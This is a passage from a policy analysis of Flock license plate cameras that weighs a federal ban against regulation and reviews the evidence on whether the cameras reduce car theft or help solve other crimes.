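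A sheriff who drops a police tool gives something up, so his testimony carries more weight than a similar speech from a politician. It is good evidence that an experienced user can find the loss of privacy too great, but it doesn't show that most do.

### Where left and right differ

Sullum quotes the Vox writer Caitlin Dewey, who found that critics on the right typically attack the cameras as government overreach, while those on the left often connect them with corporate surveillance, racist policing, abortion and immigration enforcement. The sponsors' language fits this pattern. Ocasio-Cortez wants to protect Americans from "both corporate and government surveillance", and Sanders speaks of "AI oligarchs". Burlison and Massie criticize governments and government spending. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Ban Flock Act would let private owners keep their cameras.

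They disagree more sharply about the border. Many on the left consider immigration enforcement one of the main abuses of the cameras. Massie's bill would still allow federal funding for cameras within a mile of the northern and southern borders to detect unlawful entry and smuggling, whereas the Ban Flock Act has no such reported exception.

Support for a ban crosses party lines. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cosponsored Massie's bill alongside Lauren Boebert and Paul Gosar, two of the most conservative Republicans in the House. In the Arizona governor's race, the Republican Andy Biggs said he would likely support a statewide ban on police use of Flock, while the Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, preferred to let each community decide (Barchenger, 2026, *Hobbs and Biggs disagree on Flock*).

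### What police would lose

Critics of a ban say that its supporters give too little weight to the crimes that police would fail to solve. Two weeks after announcing his decision, Teeple himself called Flock "instrumental" in finding a suspect after a hit-and-run that injured a boy, according to Blasius (2026), in *Pinal County sheriff*. Meyer notes that plate readers and facial recognition also helped the FBI track down suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Langley, Flock's chief executive, has accused the company's critics of wanting to "normalize lawlessness" and "let murderers go free", according to Stanley (2026), in *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics*.

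Sanders doesn't deny that the cameras help police. He says that everyone wants to catch criminals, but that a democratic society does not do it "at the expense of giving away our very basic freedoms". Teeple knowingly accepted the same trade-off. Their position is consistent, but neither estimates how many cases would go unsolved without the cameras. The position is easy to accept if the cameras rarely make the difference in a case, but victims would lose a great deal if the cameras regularly lead police to murderers or missing children.

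### Whether rules would be enough

Critics also doubt that a ban is necessary, and some of them share most of the privacy concerns above. Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice told senators, "We're not asking for you to turn the cameras off", according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). His group's model bill would usually require a warrant for officials to view historical location data and would limit retention and sharing, but Whitney said police could still find a missing child or a stolen car. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also thought Congress could balance privacy and security. Chenoweth's *Facing backlash, Flock calls for state rules on its cameras* (2026) reports that Flock itself agrees more guardrails are needed and expects many state bills in 2027.

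Supporters of a ban can reply that legislators have had years to write such rules. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, Hawley says that Americans' only protection is effectively one company's internal policies. Langley told Meyer he had hoped state and local lawmakers would quickly make Flock's optional safeguards mandatory, but "they haven't." That record justifies some pessimism, but it is a strange argument for a federal ban, because a ban also needs legislators to act.

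The ACLU's evidence is also weaker against a warrant rule than against Flock's own safeguards. An officer can easily type a false reason into a search box, but a warrant requires a judge outside the department to approve the search beforehand. The Institute for Justice dismisses Flock's August changes as "window dressing" but asks for warrants. The software would also have to block searches without a warrant, or officers could still break the rule. Even then, a warrant controls only who may look at the records. The cameras would still record everyone, which is what Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez object to.

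## The case for keeping the cameras under rules

Those who want to keep the cameras disagree about how dangerous the network is. Flock and its police supporters see a valuable tool that a few officers abuse. Hawley, whose Senate subcommittee investigated the company, thinks the network threatens liberty as it now operates, but that Congress can control it by law.

Flock's spokesperson did not respond to Smalley's request for comment for an article on the Ban Flock Act and Hawley's bill, and no major police organization appears to have addressed the act directly. The defense of the cameras comes mostly from replies that Flock and police officials gave to other critics in August and September.

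### What Flock and police supporters argue

Supporters mainly argue that the cameras help police solve serious crimes and find missing people. Langley says they help solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 alone the system detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, told the news service The Center Square that the cameras had helped police return more than 10,000 missing people safely in 2025. These are Flock's own numbers, and they do not show how many of the cases police would have solved without the cameras.

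The argument holds even if the true figure is below a million, though. *Congress is playing catch-up with Flock cameras* (Jones, 2026) reports that Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, said the cameras had recently helped police in her state find a person with dementia. Cases like that are probably the best argument for the cameras, because hours matter, the person may already be in another county and nobody is under suspicion. If a ban slowed such a search, one family could suffer a terrible loss, while most drivers never notice any harm from the cameras.

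Flock also argues that a license plate isn't private. The law requires drivers to display one so that police and others can identify the car, and an officer on a street corner may read as many as he likes. Flock says in a fact sheet that courts have consistently found no Fourth Amendment violation in photographing vehicles on public roads. Hawley, who also wants police to have cameras, calls the constitutional limits unsettled. When Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky accused Flock of endangering Fourth Amendment rights, Langley replied, "We believe in the constitution at Flock", according to Semafor's *Politicians criticize Flock cameras ahead of midterms* (2026).

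Haley answers the objection that sightings accumulate by saying that 99.99% of the images disappear without anyone looking at them. At 20 billion scans a month, that still leaves about two million images that somebody views. His figure is good evidence that police are not browsing through everyone's movements. It is a weaker answer to concerns about what police could look up, because an officer with an account can search for an image until the system deletes it.

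Haley says police can abuse any tool, but very few tools keep a record of the abuse. An officer who follows an ex-girlfriend in a patrol car may leave no trace of why he was on her street. If he looks up her plate in the camera system, the audit log records his name and the time. On this view, departments should punish the officer and keep the camera, as they would if he had misused his car.

Police have faced the same problem with older systems. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches", since officers had also misused the FBI's criminal justice information. Police still use the FBI's files, which supports Haley. But if the problem was so easy to foresee, I don't see why Flock left some of its main safeguards optional for years. Flock's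 data can also show a stalker where someone's car was last night, which a criminal record can't.

Flock's last argument is that communities should decide how long to keep the data and how widely to share it. Langley describes existing customers' retention periods as "democratically approved". The company argues in *For Real Communities, Public Safety Is Not Hypothetical* that keeping data for less time may leave some crimes unsolved and that sharing less will probably limit a department's reach, so communities should weigh these choices openly. A town with many car thefts might reasonably choose differently from a town with few. But the cameras also record people driving through who had no vote on the local policy.

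### Divisions among the police

Chuck Wexler, who directs the policing think tank Police Executive Research Forum, told the Associated Press that a community has a legitimate interest both in how police use information and in how well they prevent crime. He thought a balance between the two was possible, but "more likely to come from department policy than company changes".

Wexler emphasizes the role of police departments, while Flock relies heavily on software and Hawley on federal law. A police chief can fire someone quickly, which neither software nor federal law can do. In August the Savannah Police Department in Georgia fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that included searching for friends and family. The department said it learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary. The case supports Wexler's view that departments matter,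 but also suggests that they need good software to find misuse.

Other police officials reject the cameras or some uses of them. Teeple, the Arizona sheriff, ended his county's contract. Smalley reports that some officers and prosecutors have questioned whether Flock searches are constitutional. She also links to coverage of a police union in Washington, DC, that opposes using the cameras to investigate officers. The union's objection is narrower than Teeple's, but it complicates the argument that people who do nothing wrong have nothing to fear.

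### Flock's August promises

Langley announced Flock's changes on August 13, 2026. Besides the shorter default retention period, the required case codes and the filter on outside searches, he promised closer monitoring of the officers who use the system.

The main tool is Audit Assistance, which Flock introduced about sixteen weeks earlier. It flags abnormal search activity for an administrator at the customer's agency. More than a third of customers had adopted it voluntarily, and Langley said recent reviews had been associated with the arrests of several officers. Flock will require all police customers to use it by the end of 2026. The company will also add a lockout that suspends a user whose searches meet its definition of abnormal behavior until an administrator reviews the searches.

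The lockout may be the most useful of these changes because it could stop a stalker after a few searches rather than hundreds. Its value depends on how the trigger is defined, since an officer who looks up his ex-wife once a week may be hard to tell from a detective following a suspect. The administrator who decides whether to restore access works for the same agency as the officer. Security Management, the magazine of ASIS International, said in *Clocking Flock* that many of the changes would work only if customers enforced them.

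Flock also began requiring a second login step at the beginning of August, so a stolen password alone should no longer open an account. It hired the security firm Bishop Fox to examine its products and promised to publish a summary of the findings in September. Langley urged every agency to publish a transparency page showing its retention period, sharing partners and search activity. More than 1,500 of the about 7,000 agencies that lease the cameras had done so.

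Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University who studies police surveillance, called Flock's changes "better than the opposite". He also wanted the public to keep debating the rules and judges to check access to the records, but none of the changes involves a judge.

### Why Flock wants a law

Langley had complained that lawmakers were slow to act. Haley went further in a letter to Hawley that Meyer quotes, writing that people's privacy should not rest on "one vendor's good judgment", on who happens to run the company or on what is profitable for it. He added that Flock had consistently supported "clear, sensible legislation".

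This concedes one of the critics' main points. If privacy should not depend on Flock's judgment, the August changes are not enough by themselves, because a future chief executive could reverse them.

Flock also has a commercial reason to want legislation. Haley told The Center Square that the company was working to make its policies the basis of future privacy law. He said a company that has built its product to comply with laws that don't exist yet benefits when they pass because it has a head start, which he called "noble".

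A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and a law would bind competitors that have promised less. But a law copied from Flock's policies would change little about Flock. The company would show its support more clearly by accepting stricter rules, such as a warrant requirement or a retention limit that existing customers could not waive. Haley's letter, as Meyer and Hawley describe it, supports legislation in general.

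### Hawley's investigation

Hawley opened his investigation on August 26 with a letter asking Langley for documents by September 8 on how Flock collects, keeps and shares its data. He published the letter in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). He wrote that he wanted police to have tools to catch offenders, but that "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built". The letter also listed cases of officers misusing the system and police arresting or stopping the wrong people. On September 3 he also wrote to Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon, as he announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).

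Two days after the first letter, Hawley explained his reasoning in an op-ed that cited James Otis, a Boston lawyer. In 1761 Otis went to court against writs of assistance, which let customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. Hawley pointed out that Otis objected to authority with no rules to limit it, not to law enforcement or searches themselves. Hawley thinks the camera network has the same fault, and he called for rules that cover every company and last longer than the current chief executives.

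The comparison to writs of assistance supports regulation over a ban, since the United States rejected the writs but still allows customs searches. But the Fourth Amendment responded to such writs by requiring warrants to specify the place to search and the reason. A rule that lets police approve their own searches would fall well short of that standard.

Hawley invited the chief executives of all four companies to his September 23 hearing, but all declined, according to his *Press Releases* page. The witnesses included Marlow of the ACLU, Teeple, Whitney of the Institute for Justice and Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail after police wrongly connected her car with a crime. Flock sent some written answers. Hawley says the company agreed that Congress needs to create a federal framework and admitted adding some of its safeguards after public scrutiny.

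### What the Stop Flock Abuse Act would change

Hawley announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30. CBS News' *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras* and Smalley both describe the bill as introduced, but Hawley says in his own release that he "will introduce" it. Four days later, Hardin's *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act* (2026) also described the introduction as still to come. As with the Ban Flock Act, the bill's exact wording will matter a good deal.

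Its most important rule would require written approval before an officer could run a search. Officers can now search without anyone else's approval. Hawley's letter described a Milwaukee officer accused of looking up his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, entering "investigation" each time. Under a strict approval rule, he would have had to get someone else to approve all 179 searches or find a way around the rule.

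The reviewer would probably be a supervisor, since neither Hardin nor Smalley mentions a judge. According to Jones, Flock has 140,000 monthly users, or about 20 for each agency that leases its cameras. If each user searched once a day, an average agency would have about 20 requests a day to review. A sergeant could read that many, but a busy one might sign them without reading them. A kidnapping would need a faster procedure, and a dishonest officer could exploit any emergency exception.

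Supervisors would also have to audit searches routinely for warning signs. This requirement resembles Flock's Audit Assistance, but a federal law would apply to every vendor's customers, and Flock could not withdraw it.

The bill would require companies and police to delete driver data after ten days. It presumably makes an exception for evidence in active investigations, since police would otherwise lose the photograph of a getaway car before trial. The ten-day limit is longer than Flock's new default, but it would shorten retention for the many cameras that still keep data for 30 days.

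Hawley's bill would bar companies and local governments from selling or sharing location data with anyone outside government. That would keep the records from insurers and data brokers, but not from ICE, which is part of the government. Neither Hardin nor Smalley describes anything in the bill that would stop a local officer from searching on ICE's behalf if a supervisor approved. Police departments could also continue to share data with each other, so the nationwide network would remain. Someone who mainly fears immigration enforcement would therefore gain much less from Hawley's bill than from the Ban Flock Act.

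Hardin reports that the companies would also have to encrypt the data, store it only in the United States and avoid hardware and software from foreign adversaries. Hawley's op-ed had raised the use of gig workers in the Philippines to classify camera footage. The foreign-adversary rule would not affect those workers, because the Philippines is a US ally. The storage rule might not either, if they viewed images stored on American servers.

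The ban on facial recognition would change little at Flock, which says it doesn't use the technology. The ban could stop a competitor from adding it, or Flock from adding it later. Searches by clothing and build could apparently continue.

Smalley writes that the bill would shield driver data from public records requests. This would protect drivers from stalkers outside the police, who might otherwise request the records, but it could also make misuse harder to discover. According to Hawley's letter, the Milwaukee case came to light when a private citizen looked up his plate on a public website. Such sites probably depend on search logs that police departments have released. If "driver data" includes the plates in those logs, the bill would remove a check that exposed misuse when the official audit did not. Flock also has reason to want that wording fixed, because Haley defends the cameras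 partly by saying that evidence of abuse goes into the audit log and is "a public record".

### Other federal proposals for rules

Britt and Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, took a more cautious approach in September, when they asked the Justice Department to recommend safeguards for state and local police, including access limits, audits and supervisor review. They also asked the department to report by October 21 how much federal money has paid for plate readers and what conditions came with it.

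The question about money matters because the department already helps police buy such technology. Jones notes that its main grant program for local criminal justice provides hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a separate $300 million program announced this summer can pay for plate readers. The Ban Flock Act would use federal money to make towns give up the cameras. The same money could instead be used to make them adopt audits and delete records sooner, which many police departments would accept much more readily. Warnock and Britt have not proposed that condition, but they asked whether police departments that abuse federally funded systems can face financial penalties.

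A House bill, H.R. 9716, would restrict federal agencies more directly by requiring them to get a warrant from a federal judge to access data from local surveillance systems, including plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The attorney general would also have to keep a list of the surveillance technology that state and local police use. The warrant requirement would restrict the flow of local records to ICE, which Hawley's bill apparently does not do, but it would not limit what local officers can look up.

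### Rules that states already have

More than a dozen states have already passed laws on police technologies such as facial recognition, drones and plate readers, according to Watford, reporting for the news service Stateline. The rules on plate readers differ enormously, as the retention periods show.

| Rule | How long police may keep an ordinary sighting |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
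| Ban Flock Act, for any use Congress later authorizes | 48 hours |
| Washington State, as first proposed | 72 hours |
| Flock's default for new police customers | 7 days |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act | 10 days |
| Washington State, as enacted | 21 days |
| Flock's previous default | 30 days |
| Alabama | 5 years |

The newspaper site HeraldNet reports that police can keep plate sightings for three minutes in New Hampshire and five years in Alabama. A sighting kept for three minutes is useful only for hot lists and perhaps a chase in progress. With five years of sightings, police can reconstruct much of a person's life, including visits to a doctor years ago. Either limit would count as keeping the cameras under rules, so preferring regulation to a ban leaves open how long police could keep the data.

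Washington's law, Senate Bill 6002, is a recent attempt at compromise. Police may use plate readers only to investigate felonies and gross misdemeanors (the more serious class of lesser crimes), find stolen cars and people with arrest warrants, and search for missing or endangered people, according to *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). They must delete other data after 21 days. Lawmakers were responding partly to fears that immigration authorities or states with restrictive abortion laws would use the records.

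Washington State's bill first proposed a 72-hour limit on keeping data. The final law set the limit at 21 days, down from the 30-day Flock default that most agencies in the state were using. Critics also thought the list of permitted uses was too broad. Supporters of regulation can fairly cite Washington as a legislature that acted, while supporters of a ban can point out that negotiations weakened a strict limit.

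The list of uses may matter more than the retention period. A Washington officer who looks up an ex-partner now breaks state law as well as department policy, even if the sighting is only an hour old. But under the Ban Flock Act, Washington, like New Hampshire, would apparently have to replace its law with a ban to keep its federal money.

### Whether such a tool can be regulated

Defenders have not directly answered Sanders's view that the cameras are too hard to regulate, but they have a fairly good answer available.

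Plate readers are in some ways easier to regulate than other police tools, because the system records every search and a few companies run the software that thousands of agencies use. When Flock removed federal accounts from nationwide searches in 2025, it did not need to retrain officers. A law requiring vendors to block searches that lack an approval or a case code could take effect in the same way. How officers stop cars or question people is much harder to regulate, since nothing forces them to record what they did.

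Sanders warns that a widely used tool is hard to rein in, but that difficulty may apply to a ban as well as to regulation. Thousands of agencies already use the cameras, and most would probably accept a ten-day limit more readily than the loss of the cameras.

Software can require a case code, but it cannot check whether the reason for a search is true. An officer can enter the code of a real case and look up an unrelated plate. Somebody has to compare the search with the case file, and under both Flock's policy and Hawley's bill, that person would normally work for the officer's own department. Adding the Institute for Justice's warrant requirement to Hawley's bill would bring in an outside judge and make the rules considerably stronger than anything Flock has promised.

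Marlow told Smalley it was "a very good sign" that leaders of both parties were sponsoring bills, though he still wants a ban. Hawley could reply that most laws reduce a danger without eliminating it, and that a complete ban would also stop police from using the cameras to find missing people.

Lawmakers also need accurate information to write good rules. Tristan Leavitt, a state delegate in West Virginia, told The Center Square that it is very difficult to decide what a legislature should do "if you are not getting straight information directly from Flock". Flock's inaccurate statements about federal agencies give him some reason to worry. Congress has stronger means of getting that information than a state delegate does. Hawley invited the four chief executives to testify, and a Senate committee can subpoena witnesses who decline.

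## Do the cameras help solve or prevent crime?

License plate readers help police find some stolen cars and suspects, and the best recent study suggests that fixed cameras may also reduce car theft. The evidence that the cameras reduce other crimes is weak. Nobody has a good estimate of how many cases police would fail to solve without the cameras, which is the number that matters most in the argument over a ban.

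### Four different claims

Defenders of the cameras often treat four claims as one: that the cameras reduce crime, and that they help police solve more cases, recover more stolen cars and find more missing people. Each could be true without the others. For example, police might recover more stolen cars even if thieves steal just as many.

To show that cameras reduce crime, researchers have to compare places that got them with similar places that didn't, ideally choosing at random which places get cameras. Carr's *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* describes two ways the cameras could work. Police might catch more offenders, who then can't commit further crimes, or a higher risk of arrest might deter potential offenders. Deterrence depends on potential offenders noticing that the risk has changed.

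The usual measure of solved cases is the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police close, mostly by arresting someone. A camera raises the rate only if it leads to an arrest police would not have made otherwise. Many stolen cars also turn up without a camera's help, so police might have recovered a car even if no camera had spotted it.

The cameras' effect on searches for missing people is the hardest to study, because no one would randomly withhold camera records while looking for a lost child. Someone independent of Flock and the police could still review individual cases and estimate how long each search would have taken without the cameras.

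### Where Flock's figures come from

Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) concludes that the company's technology assisted in about 20% of the cases its police customers cleared in 2025. The figure comes from a survey of those customers, which nearly 700 agencies in 43 states answered. Agencies that tracked results gave counts, and the others estimated what share of their solved cases had involved Flock. The company weighted the estimates using FBI crime data.

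Flock's figure of one million covers much more than solved cases. It includes investigations in which police searched the system or got a lead, help for neighboring departments, and drone flights. Flock calls the total a "directional" estimate of investigations and incidents that its products supported. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) reported that the company's own method undercuts its chief executive's claim that the technology had "solved" a million crimes.

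The two claims are far apart. If 20% of cleared cases came to a million, Flock's customers would have to clear five million cases a year. An earlier Flock study implied that the whole country had about 7 million reported crimes, and Flock puts its customers' share of crime at a little over 40%, or roughly 3 million. The new survey may count more types of offense, but even if that doubled the customers' total, they would have to clear more than 80% of their reported crimes. Flock says that most reported crimes go unsolved.

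Another well-known claim comes from the earlier study, Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024), which estimated that the technology is used to solve over 700,000 crimes a year. According to the company's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, Flock surveyed customers between April and June 2023 and isolated the effect of the cameras using a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. The commentator Richard Hanania writes in *Flock, Mass Surveillance, and the Collapse* that the survey asked how many arrests police could directly attribute to a Flock camera, and that only 123 agencies gave data the researchers considered adequate.

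Two Flock employees wrote the paper with two academics. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said "I personally would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had found police departments' information "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis. Six other criminal justice academics faulted the study when Forbes asked about it in 2024.

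Flock's newer survey is also hard to reconcile with the 10% claim. If customers handle about 40% of the country's crime, clear fewer than half of their cases and use Flock in 20% of the cases they clear, then Flock is used in clearing at most about 4% of reported crime.

Flock estimated the number of missing people its cameras helped find by projecting the responding agencies' counts onto all its customers. Two versions of the calculation gave 9,900 and 11,900. The company then recalculated them 1,000 times with different mixes of agencies, which produced a range of 8,000 to 19,600. That range accounts for chance in which agencies responded, but not for the possibility that agencies with a success to report were more willing to respond, or that they credited the cameras with people they would have found anyway.

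### Randomized trials with patrol cars

The studies with the strongest designs tested an older technology, license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues ran a trial in Northern Virginia in 2010, which the Justice Department summarizes in CrimeSolutions' *License Plate Recognition Technology*. They chose 30 small areas with a lot of car theft and randomly assigned 15 to patrols with readers. Four officers made half-hour visits over 30 working days. In the next 30 days, neither car theft nor crime in general differed significantly between these areas and the other 15.

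Bruce Taylor, Christopher Koper and Daniel Woods reported a larger trial in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012). In 2008 and 2009 they identified 117 routes in Mesa, each about a mile long, where thieves often drove stolen cars. A police car theft unit used plate readers on 45 routes and checked plates by hand on another 45, while the other 27 got ordinary patrols. Two weeks later, car theft was no lower on the routes with readers than on those with hand checks. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams wrote in *City Journal* that the readers did lead to more recoveries and arrests.

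A later experiment had a similar result. *Do license plate readers enhance the initial and residual deterrent effects* (Koper et al., 2021) compared 785 patrols at 33 crime hot spots in a large suburban area. Officers with readers recovered more stolen cars but didn't make more arrests, and the readers didn't delay or prevent the next call to police from the same place.

The Justice Department rates license plate readers "Ineffective" based on the Virginia and Mesa trials. The rating is a fair guide for a police department that wants to put a few readers on patrol cars to deter theft, but it is much less informative about Flock's network. The patrol car readers scanned 8,000 to 10,000 plates in a shift, and officers used them mainly to spot stolen cars. Flock's fixed cameras run day and night, and detectives can search the records afterward, across many agencies and without a plate number.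 The Virginia trial was also so small that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Fixed cameras and solved cases

*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019), the first large study of fixed cameras, tracked how often and how quickly police closed cases in Charlotte, North Carolina, which had installed nearly 100 of them. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the cameras arrived, especially where there were many cameras. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between cases. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* notes that Charlotte was also running a real-time crime center and an extensive network of ordinary cameras.

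Clearance rates in Atlanta, Flock's home city, have not risen despite a network of more than 28,000 cameras of various kinds, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). This is evidence against a large benefit, though rates might have fallen without the cameras.

*An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (2025), by John Shjarback and James Sarkos, examined Atlantic City, New Jersey, which put fixed readers from another vendor on every road in and out. It found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes after the expansion, but no fall in violent crime overall. Police solved a larger share of shootings, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The city had started another crime program in the same month, so the researchers could not separate their effects.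 Car theft was not falling nationally at the time, so a national trend is less likely to explain the drop in car thefts.

Police in Atlantic City made little use of live alerts. They recorded only 72 vehicle stops after alerts in two years, and the cameras covered traffic only 61% of the time, Shjarback wrote in City Journal. If the cameras reduced crime there, they probably did so by helping detectives or deterring offenders. Shjarback says records of cars entering and leaving the city helped detectives build cases in drive-by shootings.

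Such cases matter even where clearance rates don't change. A camera that supplies the only lead in two murders a year helps the victims' families a great deal, but would barely change a big city's clearance rate.

### The 2026 study of car theft

Mourtgos and Adams, both former police officers, released the largest study so far as a working paper in August 2026. They used FBI data to compare 216 agencies that switched on their first Flock camera between 2017 and 2023 with agencies that had not adopted Flock. Because the agencies started at different times, a single national event was less likely to distort the result. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

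In the year after the cameras began operating, car theft fell about 11% relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which Mourtgos and Adams take as a sign that the cameras caused the drop in car theft. They did not study violent crime.

Car theft arrests rose by about 16%. Nationally, police cleared 8.2% of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023, so an increase of that size would raise the rate to only about 9.5%. Arrests had started rising before the cameras were on, so the cameras can't account for the whole increase.

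Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but the typical recovered car turned up about six hours sooner. Flock says that 42% of the agencies responding to its survey used Flock in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. That can be true even though the share recovered did not rise, if many of those cars would have turned up anyway. Owners find some stolen cars themselves, and thieves abandon or crash others.

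The main critic is Matthew West of the Institute for Justice, which wants a warrant requirement. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) sets out his objections. West found that thefts were already falling and arrests rising months before the cameras went live. He also found that the 11% drop appears only when the analysis gives more weight to agencies with more car theft. When agencies are weighted equally or by population, there is no statistically significant change.

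The heavier weighting makes sense for estimating how many thefts the cameras prevented in total. The cameras may well help most where theft is worst, which is how Flock interprets the result. But departments often buy cameras when car theft is unusually high, and an unusual spike tends to subside on its own. A natural decline could therefore most easily be mistaken for an effect of the cameras in the places with the most theft.

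West also mentions the "Kia Challenge", a social media trend that led to a wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts at different times in different places. This could have skewed the results, and Mourtgos and Adams's comparison with other property crime would not rule that out, because the trend affected only cars. On the other hand, some of the comparison agencies may have had license plate readers from other vendors, which would make Flock's cameras look less effective than they are.

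The study is still the best evidence that fixed cameras prevent any crime. They plausibly reduce car theft, but probably by less than 11%. The result also gives little support to Hanania's view that Flock likely explains the recent nationwide fall in crime. The study found no significant effect on other property crime, and car theft surged after 2019, while Flock was expanding.

More evidence should already exist. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a study of fixed cameras that 93 agencies had agreed to join. The institute lists the project as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications from it.

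### What 75 million scans produced in Austin

Austin, Texas, published unusually complete figures because its city council had ordered an audit. The table covers the first nine months of its program, from March to December 2024. The counts of scans, matches and arrests come from Austin Monitor's *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot* (2025). The stolen vehicle figure comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to extend license plate reader pilot program*, and the missing person figure comes from its *License plate readers in Austin will end after privacy concerns*.

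| Result | Number | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Plates scanned | About 75 million | |
| Hot list matches | More than 13,000 | 1 per 5,800 scans |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 176 | 1 per 74 matches |
| Arrests | 165 | 1 per 79 matches |
| Missing people found | 1 | 1 per 13,000 matches |

The cameras made about 450,000 scans for each arrest, and more than 99.9% of scans matched nothing. An assistant police chief told the council that most arrests were for stolen vehicles or outstanding warrants, according to The Austin Chronicle. Others were for murder, robbery and sexual assault.

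One arrest for every 79 matches does not mean that the other 78 were errors, because one wanted car can set off many alerts and often no officer is free to respond. Some of the arrests may also have come from searches of stored records rather than alerts. When the LAPD Office of the Inspector General reviewed alerts, its categories included alerts with no action taken, duplicates and cars that turned out not to be stolen.

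An alert seems much more likely to lead to an arrest or a recovered vehicle once an officer responds. Police in Piedmont, California, responded to 250 alerts in 2025, made 24 arrests and recovered 38 stolen vehicles, according to the department's report in Piedmont Exedra (2026).

Austin's single missing person is hard to reconcile with Flock's national estimate of 10,000 people a year. Spread evenly over the US population, that estimate would mean about 22 people in nine months for a city of a million, roughly Austin's size. Austin is only one city, and only 40 of its nearly 500 readers were stationary in April 2025, according to The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025). Still, the gap is large enough that Flock should publish the counts behind its estimate.

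Virginia may soon provide better data. State law now requires an annual statewide report on police use of the readers, and the report will draw on camera and crime records, according to the Virginia State Police's *Automated License Plate Reader Reporting Requirements* (2026).

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Car theft fell 23% nationally in 2025 and 34% in Colorado, according to The Denver Gazette's *Colorado auto thefts drop 56% from 2021 levels*. A city that installed cameras at the start of 2025 and saw a 23% drop that year would only have matched the national decline.

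Cities also tend to change several things at once. Car thefts in Aurora, Colorado, fell from 6,801 in 2022 to 2,059 in 2025. The City of Aurora (2026) credits license plate readers, drones, extra policing of hot spots, a community program called MetroTrack and a new policy that lets officers chase suspected stolen cars. The two totals don't show how much the readers contributed.

The choice of dates and method can reverse a result. Forbes found that San Marino, California, had 60 burglaries in 2019 and 63 in 2023, although Flock had advertised a 70% drop there. The Reason Foundation reports that researchers studying roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, found less violent crime in a simple comparison, but more once they adjusted for the season.

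Police in Eugene, Oregon, said they recovered stolen cars 30% faster while their cameras were running, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025). They reported an average recovery time of 15.3 hours, compared with nearly 50 hours in 2024. That is a drop of about 69%, so the 30% must refer to a different comparison. If it refers to the months of 2025 without cameras, recoveries in those months took about 22 hours, and most of the improvement since 2024 was not due to the cameras.

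### Cities that switched the cameras off

Opponents can make the same mistake when a city removes its cameras. Denver installed more than 100 in May 2024, and its Flock contract expired at the end of March 2026. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026) reports that thieves stole 312 cars there that April, down from 439 in April 2025, when the cameras were on. That 29% drop covers only one month, at a time when car theft was falling across the state. Thefts might have fallen further with the cameras on.

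Denver had other reasons for improvement too. Since 2023, owners have been able to let police track a stolen car by GPS, and reported thefts at the airport fell from 734 in 2023 to 76 by early November 2025, according to Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025). The city won't be a test case for long, because it has contracted with Axon for replacement readers, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

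Austin ended its license plate reader program in June 2025. A useful study would compare Austin with similar Texas cities that kept their cameras, but nobody seems to have published one. The results might not apply to a typical Flock city, because most of Austin's readers were on patrol cars. Tempe and Cave Creek switched off their cameras in August 2026, too recently to show much. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after Tempe's decision, Flock predicted cases there would take longer to solve. Police records could eventually show whether Flock was right.

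The cancellations could test the cameras' effect better than the installations did. Police departments often buy cameras because car theft is rising, which makes it hard to separate the cameras' effect from the trend. Cities have mostly dropped them over concerns about privacy and misuse, which have little to do with local car theft. Researchers could compare cities that quit at different times with cities that stayed, as Mourtgos and Adams did for adoption. They would have to exclude places like Denver that only changed vendors, and account for private and neighboring towns' cameras that police can still search.

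## Misuse and error, and whether safeguards catch them

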